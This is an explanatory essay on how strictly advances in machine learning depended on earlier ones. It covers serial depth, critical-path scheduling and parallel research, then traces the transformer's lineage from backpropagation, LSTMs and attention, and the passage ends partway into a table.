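# Dependency chains in machine learning progress and how much each advance needed its predecessors

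## What an algorithmic advance is, and why the order of discovery matters

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its best-known products today are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. These models have improved because developers have used more computing power and because researchers have found better ways to build and train them. An algorithmic advance is a change in how a model is built or trained, other than using more computing power, that gives better results or the same results with less computation.

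Later algorithmic advances often use earlier ones, but it is harder to tell how strictly each needed its predecessors. How strict these dependencies are determines how much faster research could go if many more people or machines worked on it at once. Much of this depends on technical details, starting with how models are trained.

### Training, loss and compute

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. A language model takes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The parameters start random, so the first predictions are useless. Training adjusts the parameters until the predictions fit real text.

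The measure of fit is the loss, a model's average prediction error over a large body of text, where lower is better. The error on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The error is 0.69 if that probability was one half, 1.39 if it was one quarter, and zero if it was one. Even a perfect model would have a loss above zero, because in ordinary writing the earlier words don't fully determine the next one.

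Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer runs a batch of text through the network, works out the loss, and then goes back through the calculation from output to input. This backward pass, backpropagation, yields a gradient: for every parameter, a number for how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter alone changed slightly. The optimizer, which is the rule for using the gradient, then moves each parameter a little way in the direction that reduces the loss. In the simplest version,

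new value = old value − learning rate × gradient,

where the learning rate sets the size of the step. Then the next batch comes in. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, trained a base model for 100,000 such steps, which took about 12 hours on one machine with eight graphics chips. Each step starts from the parameters that the previous step left, so the steps have to run in order, although many chips can share the work inside a single step.

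Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A standard model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four for the backward pass. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. More compute allows a larger model, more text or both, and usually lowers the loss. An algorithmic advance lowers the loss with the same amount of compute.

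### What researchers can change

A network's architecture is what each layer computes and how the layers connect. A change of architecture can be large, such as a switch from one family of network to another, or small, such as a new activation function. An activation function is a simple curve that the network applies to its intermediate numbers so that the layers can do more than add and multiply.

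Researchers can also change the optimizer. The simple rule above uses one learning rate for every parameter. Adam, a common alternative, gives each parameter its own step size, based on running averages of the parameter's gradient and the gradient's square. The learning rate can also change during training. Vaswani and colleagues raised theirs linearly for the first 4,000 steps, then lowered it in proportion to the inverse square root of the step number.

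Advances can also come from better training data. Developers can filter out poor text, change the mix of sources, or train on text that another model wrote. In distillation, a small model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, which can take far less compute than learning the same skills from raw text.

A developer must also choose how to balance model size against data. With 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, they can train one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, two billion on 10 billion, or half a billion on 40 billion. All three runs use the same compute but will generally end at different losses. A model that is too large for the compute budget is trained on too little text, while one that is too small lacks the capacity to make use of its text. A better rule for choosing the split counts as an algorithmic advance even though the model's code doesn't change.

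Predicting the next token across a huge body of text is the first stage of training, called pre-training. In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model further on sample conversations or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and the optimizer makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, get much of their ability from post-training. Some later improvements don't change the model's parameters, such as giving it a search engine or picking the best of several answers.

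Researchers define "algorithm" differently. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) include architecture, optimizers, learning-rate schedules and the balance of model size against data, but regard data selection as hard to test cleanly in their experiments. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, groups algorithms and data together as "software". The broader definition is more practical because a developer who reaches the same result with a third of the compute saves the same amount whether the improvement came from a new layer or from cleaner text.

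### Reading in sequence and reading in parallel

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, was the leading type of language model before 2017. It processes text one token at a time, carrying two lists of numbers forward: a cell state, which serves as memory, and a hidden state, which it uses to make predictions. At each token, the network combines the new input with the previous hidden state to compute three gates, whose values lie between 0 and 1. The forget gate scales down the old memory, the input gate controls how much new content enters, and the output gate controls how much of the memory passes into the hidden state. The memory at position t is cₜ = fₜ·cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·gₜ, where f and i are the forget and input gates and g is the new content. In a simpler recurrent network, the training signal is multiplied repeatedly on its way back through the text and tends to shrink to nothing. In an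 LSTM, a forget gate close to 1 keeps the signal almost intact. But the computer needs cₜ₋₁ to calculate cₜ, so it must process the first 999 tokens before the thousandth. A single text therefore uses little of the capacity of a chip that can do thousands of operations at once. Developers can process many texts in parallel, but, as Vaswani and colleagues point out, the chip's memory limits how many when the texts are long.

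A transformer does away with the running memory. Each position in the text gets three vectors (lists of numbers), a query, a key and a value, which the network computes from its current representation of the token there. To update a position, the network multiplies that position's query by the key of each position it may draw on, number by number, and adds up the products. A function called softmax turns these totals into weights that sum to one, and the weighted average of the values becomes the output for that position. This is attention, and Vaswani and colleagues write it as

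Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V,

where Q, K and V stack the vectors of all positions into matrices and dₖ is the length of a key. Within a layer, no position's result depends on another position's result, so a chip can compute them all together as a few large matrix multiplications. In a language model a mask gives later positions zero weight; without it, the network could simply copy the token it is supposed to predict. And since a weighted average takes no account of word order, the network adds a positional encoding to its input, a pattern of numbers that marks each place in the text.

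A full transformer stacks many layers, each of which runs several attention operations in parallel and then passes each position through a small ordinary neural network. The layers run in order, but their number does not grow with the length of the text. During training, the transformer can process all positions in parallel because the whole text is available from the start. Once trained, it still generates text one token at a time, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next.

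For a text of n tokens, each represented by d numbers, Vaswani and colleagues compare the layers as follows, leaving out constant factors.

| | Recurrent layer (such as an LSTM) | Attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Operations that must run one after another | n | constant |
| Longest path between two positions | n | constant |
| Total arithmetic | n × d² | n² × d |

The middle row matters because a network learns a link between distant words more easily when the signal has fewer steps to travel. In the bottom row, the ratio of attention's arithmetic to the recurrent layer's is n/d, so attention needs less arithmetic only when n is smaller than d. With d at 512, as in the base model of 2017, attention needs about a tenth of the arithmetic for a sentence of 50 tokens and about ten times as much for a document of 5,000. At any length, attention avoids having to process the tokens one after another.

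### Compute-equivalent gain

Loss is an awkward unit for comparing advances. A fall from 3.0 to 2.9 might be a small or a large advance, depending on how much extra compute would have produced the same fall. Researchers therefore measure an advance by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to reach a given performance. If method A needs 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain loss and method B needs 10²⁰, the gain of B over A is 3.

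A developer who adopts B may keep using 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and get a better model. If the factor of 3 still holds at that level, the model will match what A would have achieved with 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI calls this larger figure, the gain multiplied by the actual training compute, "effective compute".

However, the factor may not hold at other amounts of compute. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the gain as a function, f(C), such that training with the new method on C/f(C) operations matches training with the old method on C. In the example, f is 3 when C is 3 × 10²⁰. Suppose that for a much lower loss A needs 3 × 10²² FLOP and B only 10²¹. Then f has risen to 30, and B has a scale-dependent gain, meaning that its size changes with the amount of training compute. Saying that a method is "worth 3×" is therefore incomplete without the amount of compute and the older method used as the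 baseline.

The direct way to measure a gain is to train models with each method at several sizes, plot loss against compute, and measure the horizontal distance between the two curves at a chosen loss. This takes a lot of compute for large models. For improvements made after training, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes a shortcut that uses published results. The researcher finds a smaller model with the improvement that outperforms a larger model without it, preferably one with the same architecture and training method. If the smaller model took 10²¹ FLOP to train and the larger one 5 × 10²¹, the improvement is worth at least a fivefold increase in training compute on that task. This is a lower bound because the smaller model did better than the larger one, so an even larger model might be needed to match it.

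None of this shows which earlier advances a new one depended on. Two changes can each have a gain of 3 even if any team could have tried one of them years earlier and the other made no sense before the transformer existed.

### Why the order matters

The √dₖ in the attention formula is a small example of an advance that depended on an earlier one. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of dₖ, the length of the vectors. Longer vectors therefore give more extreme dot products, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that these push the softmax into a region where gradients are tiny and learning stalls. Dividing by √dₖ brings the variance back to 1. Nobody could have looked for this fix before dot-product attention existed. By contrast, one team could improve the positional encoding while another improved the learning-rate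 schedule, and either team could then use both results in the same model.

Ten advances in a field that each take one team a year will take ten years if each advance needs the last, and additional teams will spend most of that time waiting or repeating the first team's work. If the advances are independent, ten teams can finish them in one year. Real research must lie somewhere between these extremes, depending on its serial depth, which is the length of the longest unavoidable chain of steps. Serial depth can't be determined by counting advances or from publication dates, which can show that one method came after another and could have built on it, but not that it had to.

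Extra researchers also need different things to work on. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) compares research with ordinary production. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, whereas a second paper describing the same algorithm is worth almost nothing. More research effort speeds up progress only as far as people can divide the work into distinct tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. This works well for loosely coupled advances but poorly for a strict chain.

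The order of discovery has become a practical question because AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. According to the *Technical primer* published on November 30, 2026 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, AI agents at AI companies write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. A company with enough chips can add thousands of agents far faster than it could hire and train as many people, but how much sooner the next advance arrives will depend on how many of the steps towards it can be done at the same time.

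## Dependency, serial depth and the critical path

One advance depends on another if researchers could not have made it, or would have made it much later, without the other. Papers and histories often confuse dependency with looser connections. An earlier advance A may be part of a later advance B, be a tool that made B practical, or have exposed the problem that B solves. It may also simply be an older work that B cites. All four relations occur in the work behind the residual network, a very deep type of image-recognition network that He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015).

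### Four relations between advances

B contains A if nobody can write down B without also writing down A. An ordinary block of layers turns its input x into an output F(x). A residual block outputs F(x) + x, so its layers only have to learn a correction to the input. The "+ x" is a shortcut connection, a path that carries numbers past one or more layers. Without it a residual block is an ordinary block, so the residual block contains the shortcut connection. Shortcut connections are much older than residual networks. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" mentions an early practice of linking a network's input directly to its output. Containment is the strictest of the four relations, but it may add hardly any time to the development of B. The shortcut in a residual block is a single addition, so a team that had never heard of shortcut connections could have invented them in the same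 week as the residual block.

Batch normalization was a tool. It rescales the numbers inside a network according to their average and spread over each training batch. The formula F(x) + x doesn't use it, but He and colleagues applied it after every convolution, the basic layer of an image network. They credit normalization of this kind, along with better-chosen starting parameters, with getting networks of tens of layers to learn at all. To test whether B needed a tool, a researcher can remove the tool and see whether B is still practical. The answer is usually a matter of degree and depends on whether another tool can do the same job.

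Batch normalization also helped to expose the problem that residual networks solved. Once deep networks could learn, researchers found that adding layers sometimes made them worse, even on their own training images. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Kaiming He and colleagues measured an error rate of 27.94% for an ordinary network with 18 layers and 28.54% for one with 34. The result was surprising because the deeper network could have matched the shallower one by copying its layers and having the extra ones pass their input through unchanged. With shortcuts that carried the input past some layers, the error fell from 27.88% at 18 layers to 25.03% at 34. Few people had a reason to look for this fix before deep networks could learn. But someone might have added shortcuts for another reason and noticed the benefit, so not yet knowing about a problem tends to delay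 its solution rather than rule it out.

"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" also cites VLAD, an older image retrieval method that describes a picture by how far its features lie from a set of reference points. VLAD and the residual block both work with differences, but a team could define, train and find a use for the residual block without knowing of VLAD. A reference list can't show whether the resemblance gave anyone the idea. The citation does not count as a dependency unless there is evidence that residual networks would have come later without VLAD.

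### Work, depth and the number of teams

Advances and their dependencies form a directed graph, in which an arrow runs from each prerequisite to the advance that needs it. The graph has no loops, because no advance can be its own prerequisite, even indirectly. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes a graph like this for the whole history of technology, with more than 1,550 inventions and 1,700 connections. Its arrows cover any case in which one invention improved on, applied or followed from another. One chain runs from the Colt revolver to an astronomer's camera of 1874, which borrowed the revolving mechanism, and then to the movie camera. Inventors could probably have reached the movie camera without the revolver, so a chain of such arrows can be much longer than any chain of strict dependencies.

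Suppose that the graph contains only strict dependencies, and that each advance has a duration, the time one team needs for it once its prerequisites are in place. Computer scientists use three quantities to describe how long the whole graph takes:

- T₁ is the total work, the sum of all the durations. It is also the time a single team would need.
- T∞ is the sum of the durations along the longest chain. This is the serial depth, and it is the time that an unlimited number of teams would need.
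- Tₚ is the time that p teams need.

Project managers call the longest chain the critical path, after a method for large engineering projects that Kelley and Walker presented in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (1959). Shortening an activity off this path does not shorten the project (*Linear programming*, Project Management Institute). An advance can therefore have a large compute-equivalent gain and still lie off the critical path, while one with hardly any gain of its own may lie on it because many later advances need it.

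Two limits follow for the time with p teams:

Tₚ ≥ max(T₁/p, T∞)

Tₚ ≤ T∞ + (T₁ − T∞)/p

The lower limit holds because p teams can do at most p team-years of work in a year, and because no number of teams can finish before the longest chain does. Brent (1974), in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, proved the upper limit for computer processors. To apply the proof to research, suppose every step takes one year. An unlimited number of teams would finish in T∞ years, doing s₁ steps in the first year, s₂ in the second and so on, with T₁ steps in all. With only p teams, the steps of year i take sᵢ/p years, rounded up, which is at most (sᵢ + p − 1)/p. Summing over all T∞ years gives the upper limit. MIT's *Homework 5*, from a course on software performance, extends the result to any "greedy" schedule, in which no processor is idle while it could start a step.

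Twelve advances that take one team a year each can form very different graphs. The table gives the years to finish all twelve.

| Teams | One chain of twelve | Three chains of four | Twelve independent advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 to 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 12 | 4 | 1 |

Two teams working on three chains need six years if they rotate among the chains. If they finish two chains first, they need eight, because the last chain takes four more years and only one team can work on it. Both schedules are greedy, and their lengths equal the lower and upper limits, respectively. The width is the number of steps that teams can work on at the same time. It is 3 for the three chains, so a fourth team wouldn't shorten the schedule. The largest possible speedup is T₁/T∞, which is 1 for the single chain, 3 for the three chains and 12 for the independent advances.

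### When any one of several predecessors will do

So far every advance has needed all of its predecessors. Often one of several would be enough. In *Makespan Minimization with OR-Precedence Constraints*, Happach (2019) analyses schedules in which a job can start as soon as any one of its predecessors is complete. With unlimited teams, the earliest finish of a step B is

all-of: finish(B) = duration(B) + the latest finish among its predecessors

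any-of: finish(B) = duration(B) + the earliest finish among its predecessors.

Say B takes one year and has two predecessors, one ready after five years and the other after two. B arrives after six years if it needs both, but after three if either is enough. Happach calls the chain that gets a job done soonest its minimal chain, and the length of this chain replaces T∞ in the lower limit.

A substitute route is a different set of earlier advances that would have led to the same result. If researchers happened to build B on the slower of two possible predecessors, the historical record will contain a six-year chain where three years would have been enough. Every dependency in that record may be correct, since the version of B they built did contain the slower predecessor, but this doesn't mean that anything as good as B had to wait for it.

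In Happach's model, somebody must eventually do every job, whereas researchers can leave an unused route unexplored. The best route therefore depends on the number of teams. For example, one route to a result might have four one-year steps in a row, and another might have eight independent one-year steps and a ninth that combines them. A single team would finish sooner on the first route, in four years rather than nine, but eight teams would finish sooner on the second, in two years rather than four. A small field that chooses sensibly will therefore tend to leave a record of long, narrow chains, which may overstate the serial depth that a much larger field would face.

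Researchers also don't know beforehand which route will work. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, writes that the American atomic bomb project began with five methods of producing fissionable material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. Officials changed their ranking of the methods several times between 1940 and 1943.

Scherer also recounts a calculation by the economist Richard Nelson about a fighter aircraft. Building and testing a prototype takes 20 months. With a probability of 0.4 the design is good and needs 20 more months of development; otherwise it needs 50. The expected total with one prototype is 58 months. Building two in parallel and developing only the better one reduces the expected time to 50.8 months and the cost from $90 million to $88 million. With n prototypes the expected time is 40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ months. More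 prototypes raise the chance that one is good, but they can't bring the total below 40 months, because development has to follow testing. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, thought parallel attempts most worthwhile when the technical advance is large, the best approach is very uncertain and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

### How much a single chain can speed up

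Even when every advance in a field depends on the one before it, extra teams can speed up progress a lot if the work within each advance can be divided. Suppose ten advances must happen in sequence. Each needs 2 months that nothing can shorten, such as a final large training run, and 22 team-months of search, such as trying out variants, that can be divided evenly among the teams. With p teams, the ten advances take 10 × (2 + 22/p) months.

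| Teams | Months for all ten links | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 1 |
| 2 | 130 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 42 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 22.2 | 10.8 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 12 |

The first nine extra teams save 198 months, and the next ninety save about 20. The parallelization penalty, or the shortfall from proportional speedup, therefore grows with the number of teams. Economists represent this penalty with an exponent λ below 1.

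This field has a serial depth of 240 months if it is graphed with one 24-month point per advance, which makes extra teams look useless, but only 20 months if each experiment is its own point. The possible speedup therefore depends on how much of each link is spent waiting and how much is spent searching.

The waiting is harder to remove. Trammell points out that some computations in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, so more computing power allows more experiments to run at once but doesn't shorten any of them. Shortening them takes a technical advance, such as faster chips. A chip that ran every training step twice as fast would halve the 2 months in each link and cut the minimum time for the whole chain from 20 months to 10.

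The search can speed up even if the teams don't divide it, as long as success is largely a matter of luck. Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012), in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, studied randomized search programs that run as independent copies, where the first copy to succeed stops the rest. Suppose each copy needs a fixed time x₀ plus a random search time that averages m, and its chance of success in the next month doesn't depend on how long it has already searched. The first of n copies then succeeds after an average of x₀ + m/n. With x₀ at 2 months and m at 22, this is the formula for one link. Truchet and colleagues used the running times of single copies to predict the speedup on real search problems. Their predictions closely matched the measured speedups up to 100 processor cores and were off by about 20% at 256.

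This result holds only if luck affects how long each team takes. If every team needs the same 22 months of work to find the answer, uncoordinated teams will all finish together and the extra ones will have contributed nothing.

### Where the model departs from research

Brent's proof leaves out the time processors spend fetching data and communicating. Research teams have to read one another's results and agree on who does what, which takes longer with more teams. They also need chips. If ten teams share the computing budget that one team had before, and the experiments take up nearly all of it, the 22 team-months of search will still take nearly 22 months.

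Other departures from the model favour larger fields. In the model, each step waits until its predecessors are complete, but Scherer lists overlap as one of the standard ways to save time, with a team beginning the next step before the previous one has yielded all its information. A machine learning team can likewise start building on a method when the first small experiments look good. The graph, drawn in hindsight, also leaves out dead ends. Much of researchers' effort went into ideas that failed, so the total work was larger than the successful steps suggest. Many of those failures could have happened in parallel, adding little or no depth. The exception is a failure from which the next team learns what to try. Scherer found a stronger case for running projects in sequence when one project's results improve the odds of later ones.

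The greedy schedule is perhaps the least realistic assumption of all, since people often don't take a step as soon as it becomes possible. Hourglasses need blown glass, which craftsmen in the Middle East developed about 2,000 years ago, but according to Asterisk the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. Something other than a lack of blown glass delayed the hourglass for more than a thousand years. Similarly, a five-year gap between two machine learning papers could reflect five years of necessary work, or a few months of work after a long period when nobody tried or nobody had enough computing power.

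### What evidence would reveal the graph

A field's history is one schedule that worked, so the time it took is an upper limit on the serial depth with the tools of its time. The serial depth could have been far smaller. To rule that out, someone would have to show that particular steps were unavoidable and could not have gone faster.

Experiments can test some dependencies. In an ablation, researchers remove one component from a working system and measure how much worse it gets, which tests whether the system in its current form needs that component. If a system performs as well with similar compute but without a supposedly essential predecessor, that is direct evidence of a substitute route. Multiple discovery, in which two or more teams independently make the same advance at nearly the same time, suggests that the prerequisites were in place and that neither team needed the other's work.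 Width is harder to establish because it requires evidence that teams could have worked on several different steps at once, and multiple discovery shows only that several teams could have taken the same step.

Researchers can remove an idea from a language model's knowledge and test whether the model reinvents it. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models to stop recalling one of 20 classic algorithms, then gave them programming problems that called for it. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters made 128 attempts per algorithm. Without hints, one model reinvented Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths in 55.5% of attempts, but all three failed every attempt at 9 of the 20 algorithms. With high-level hints, the models reinvented some of those 9, and with step-by-step hints, at least one attempt at every algorithm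 succeeded.

A failure in this experiment may only reflect the limits of small models, and a success may come from traces of the algorithm that the training didn't erase. The models also retained information about decades of later work that built on the missing algorithm, which they could use to reconstruct it. A sharper test of dependency would remove A and everything that followed from it, then test whether the models can produce B.

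Models that learn only from old text come closer to this. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests several such models for leaks from after their cutoff dates, using 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. A model that can recall an event from after its cutoff must have seen later text. In principle, researchers could train a capable model only on text from before 2017, with and without particular earlier papers, and see whether it arrives at the transformer.

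The most direct way to measure serial depth would be to repeat the same research project with different numbers of researchers. This is impractical with people, who can't forget what they learned the first time, but Trammell suggests doing it with AI agents. Larger and larger groups would work for a fixed period on making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. An example in MIT's exercise suggests that even two measurements could narrow the range of possible serial depths. A program takes 100 seconds on 4 processors and 10 seconds on 64. By the limits on Tₚ, its total work must be between 370 and 400 seconds and its serial depth between 3.8 and 10 seconds. With enough processors, the program would therefore run at least 37 times as fast as on a single one, but never more than about 105 times as fast.

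## The ancestry of today's language models, link by link

Nearly every language model in use today learned through backpropagation. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish mathematician, published the general method in 1970, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams used it to train neural networks that formed useful internal features. The usual history goes from there through about ten famous advances to the reasoning models of 2026, and each advance seems to need the one before it. Judging by the original papers, only some of them did.

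### From backpropagation to the encoder–decoder

In a plain recurrent network, the training signal shrinks as it passes back through the text. If each step multiplies it by 0.9, only about 0.00003 is left after 100 steps. Sepp Hochreiter described this problem, the vanishing gradient, in his 1991 diploma thesis. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) explains that this problem is why nobody in machine learning now uses the plain recurrent network unmodified. The opposite problem, an exploding gradient, is easily fixed by scaling the gradient down whenever it exceeds a set limit.

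Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997. Its original memory cell followed cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·gₜ, without the forget gate that Schmidhuber and two colleagues added in 1999. The fixed weight of 1 on the old memory kept the training signal from shrinking. The LSTM depended on backpropagation both as its training method and as the source of the problem it solved, since there was no reason to protect gradients until people trained networks with them.

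Seventeen years later, neural networks still had no established way to turn one sequence into another of a different length, as translation requires. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used two LSTMs, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the source sentence and produces a list of numbers that represents all of it. The decoder is an ordinary language model except that it starts from this list, and it writes the translation one word at a time until it produces an end marker.

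Sutskever and his co-authors used the LSTM unchanged, but in a new arrangement and at a new scale. Each LSTM had four layers of 1,000 cells, and the whole system had 384 million parameters. Five such systems with their predictions combined scored 34.8 on English-to-French translation in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones on a scale from 0 to 100. A conventional system built from tables of phrases scored 33.3.

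The LSTM was a useful tool here, but there were alternatives. Sutskever and colleagues note that plain recurrent networks could do the same job in principle but would be hard to train. In the same year, Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues built an encoder–decoder with a simpler gated unit. Hardware may explain more of the 17-year gap than any missing idea. One graphics chip processed 1,700 words per second, which Sutskever's team found too slow. With eight chips, they processed 6,300 words per second and finished training in about ten days, instead of the 37 or so it would have taken on one.

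### The bottleneck and the weighted sum

In this design, a sentence of 50 words has to fit into the same list of numbers as a sentence of five. Cho and colleagues found that their encoder–decoder translated long sentences much worse than short ones. Sutskever's team got around this problem by feeding in the source sentence backwards. This puts the first source words next to the first words of the translation, which gives the training signal a few short paths to start from. The average distance between matching words stays the same, yet the BLEU score rose from 25.9 to 30.6 and long sentences were no longer a problem. The team said they could not fully explain the effect.

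Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed the bottleneck itself. Their encoder keeps one vector for every source word instead of a single list for the sentence. Two recurrent networks read the sentence, one forwards and one backwards, and the states of both at word j together form its vector hⱼ. The decoder then builds a fresh summary of the source for each word it writes, in three steps:

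1. A small network scores every source word against the decoder's previous state: eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ).
2. A softmax turns the scores into weights: αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ).
3. The summary is the weighted sum of the vectors: cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ.

If three source words score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the summary is mostly the first word's vector. For the next word of the translation, the scores may be 0, 1 and 2, which reverses the weights. Because the weights change smoothly with the scores, backpropagation can train the scoring network with the rest of the model, and nobody has to label which words correspond. Soft weights also help with grammar. To translate "the" in "the man" into French, a system has to choose among le, la, les and l' based on the noun. The trained model gave weight to both English words and correctly produced "l'homme".

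Among models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8. A model with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.5, also beating the 50-word model without attention. After longer training, Bahdanau and colleagues reached 28.5, but the best single model from Sutskever's team, which used a fixed-length list and reversed sentences, reached 30.6. The two systems differed in size and vocabulary, so the scores alone don't establish which design was better. Given these results, a careful researcher in 2014 could have doubted whether translation needed attention.

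Attention depended on the encoder–decoder design, which several groups already had, and not on Sutskever's sequence-to-sequence paper. Histories often present attention as a descendant of that paper, but Sutskever's and Bahdanau's papers both came out in September 2014, and each cites the other. Bahdanau's system used the encoder–decoder design and solved a problem that the design had exposed. But the weighted sum in attention contains no recurrent network and needs only a set of vectors and a way to score them.

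### Attention without recurrence

Bahdanau's scores depend on the decoder's previous state, and the vectors come from recurrent networks, so the computer still had to work through both sentences word by word. In *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) did without recurrent networks on a simpler task, deciding whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. If the first says that Bob cannot sleep and the second that Bob is awake, matching "cannot sleep" with "awake" is nearly enough to show that the second follows.

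Their model applies attention directly to the word vectors. The score for a pair of words is eᵢⱼ = F(aᵢ)·F(bⱼ), where F is a small ordinary network. Because F handles each word separately, all the words can be processed at the same time, and two sentences of 20 words need only 40 runs of F. A network that took in pairs would need 400. The model labelled 86.3% of test pairs correctly with 382,000 parameters, matching the best earlier model, which combined an LSTM with attention and had 3.4 million. Accuracy rose to 86.8% when the team added self-attention, in which the words of each sentence attend to one another. Jianpeng Cheng and colleagues had developed this technique inside an LSTM, and it later became the core of the transformer.

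The basic version ignored word order, and even the extended one used very little of it. Given a sentence about horses pulling a carriage, both versions wrongly accepted that the horses were riding in a carriage pulled by a dog. The model only chose among three labels and never wrote a sentence, so it left open whether a whole translation system could be built on attention.

Jakob Uszkoreit worked on both the 2016 model and the transformer. In a note on contributions, Vaswani and colleagues credit him with proposing to replace recurrent networks with self-attention, and Noam Shazeer with scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and a way of marking position. Uszkoreit's role in both projects is better evidence of influence than a citation. It doesn't show that the transformer needed the 2016 model, since other teams were already working on the same problem with convolutions, which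 also process all positions at once. In those networks, though, the number of operations needed to relate two words grows with the distance between them.

If a word needs information from both its verb and its subject, a single weighted sum mixes the two. Multi-head attention reduces this problem by splitting each 512-number vector into eight parts of 64 and running a separate attention operation on each, which takes about as much computation as one full-size operation. The transformer's BLEU score on a development set was 25.8 with eight heads, 24.9 with one, and 25.4 with 32. The transformer also kept the encoder–decoder layout of 2014, and its decoder still attends to the encoder's output much as Bahdanau's did. It contains the 2014 weighted sum itself but works without the recurrent networks that the sum was developed with.

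### Ingredients from outside the main line

Each attention operation or small network in a transformer sits inside the formula

output = LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)).

Both the "x +" and the LayerNorm came from elsewhere. The addition is the shortcut of the residual network, which has its own line of descent. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, took the LSTM's gates, which protect a signal over many time steps, and used them to protect a signal over many layers:

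y = H(x)·T(x) + x·C(x).

H is the layer's normal computation, and the gates T and C set how much of the output comes from H and how much from the unchanged input. On handwritten digits, ordinary networks became much harder to train as they grew from 10 layers to 100, but highway networks didn't.

Seven months later He and colleagues published the residual block, F(x) + x. It is a special case of the general highway formula, which gives H(x) + x when the gates T and C are both 1, and people often call it a highway network with its gates open. The highway networks that Srivastava and colleagues trained don't include this case, because they use C = 1 − T, which removes the shortcut when T is 1.

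Kaiming He and colleagues describe the highway work as concurrent with their own, and say that its gates need extra parameters and that it had not shown better accuracy beyond 100 layers. Yet they also cite a highway paper as an earlier report of the problem they set out to solve, which is that extra layers can raise the training error. On this evidence, highway networks helped to expose the problem, but whether they also supplied the shortcut remains disputed. *Who invented deep residual learning?* (Schmidhuber, 2025) gives Schmidhuber's own timeline of the idea. *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), a survey by other researchers, describes residual networks as sharing the core idea of the LSTM independently.

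Batch normalization, which residual networks relied on, is awkward to apply to recurrent networks because it uses averages over a batch. In *Layer Normalization*, Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) instead averaged over the numbers in one layer for a single example, which works at every time step. They presented the method as especially useful for recurrent networks, but a year later it became a standard part of the transformer, which went on to replace them.

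Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed the Adam optimizer for any large problem with noisy or sparse gradients, not for language in particular. The textbook *Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* (2023) describes it as roughly a combination of two older methods, momentum and RMSprop. At this stage, Adam was more a convenience than a necessity. The teams behind four successive links in the chain each used a different optimizer: Sutskever's used plain gradient descent, Bahdanau's used Adadelta, Parikh's used Adagrad and Vaswani's used Adam.

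Subword tokens solved the problem of rare words, which was obvious in the translation systems of 2014. Bahdanau's model had a vocabulary of the 30,000 most common words in each language and replaced all others with one "unknown" marker. It scored 26.8 on the full test set but 34.2 on sentences without unknown words. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015), Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch adapted byte pair encoding, a method from data compression. The method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new symbol. In a text full of "low" and "lower", "l" and "o" merge first, then "lo" and "w". Common words end up as one token and rare words as several, so no word is unknown. A larger vocabulary gives shorter sequences but a bigger output layer. The transformer's English–German vocabulary had about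 37,000 tokens.

| Ingredient | Where it arose | Date | Relation to the transformer |
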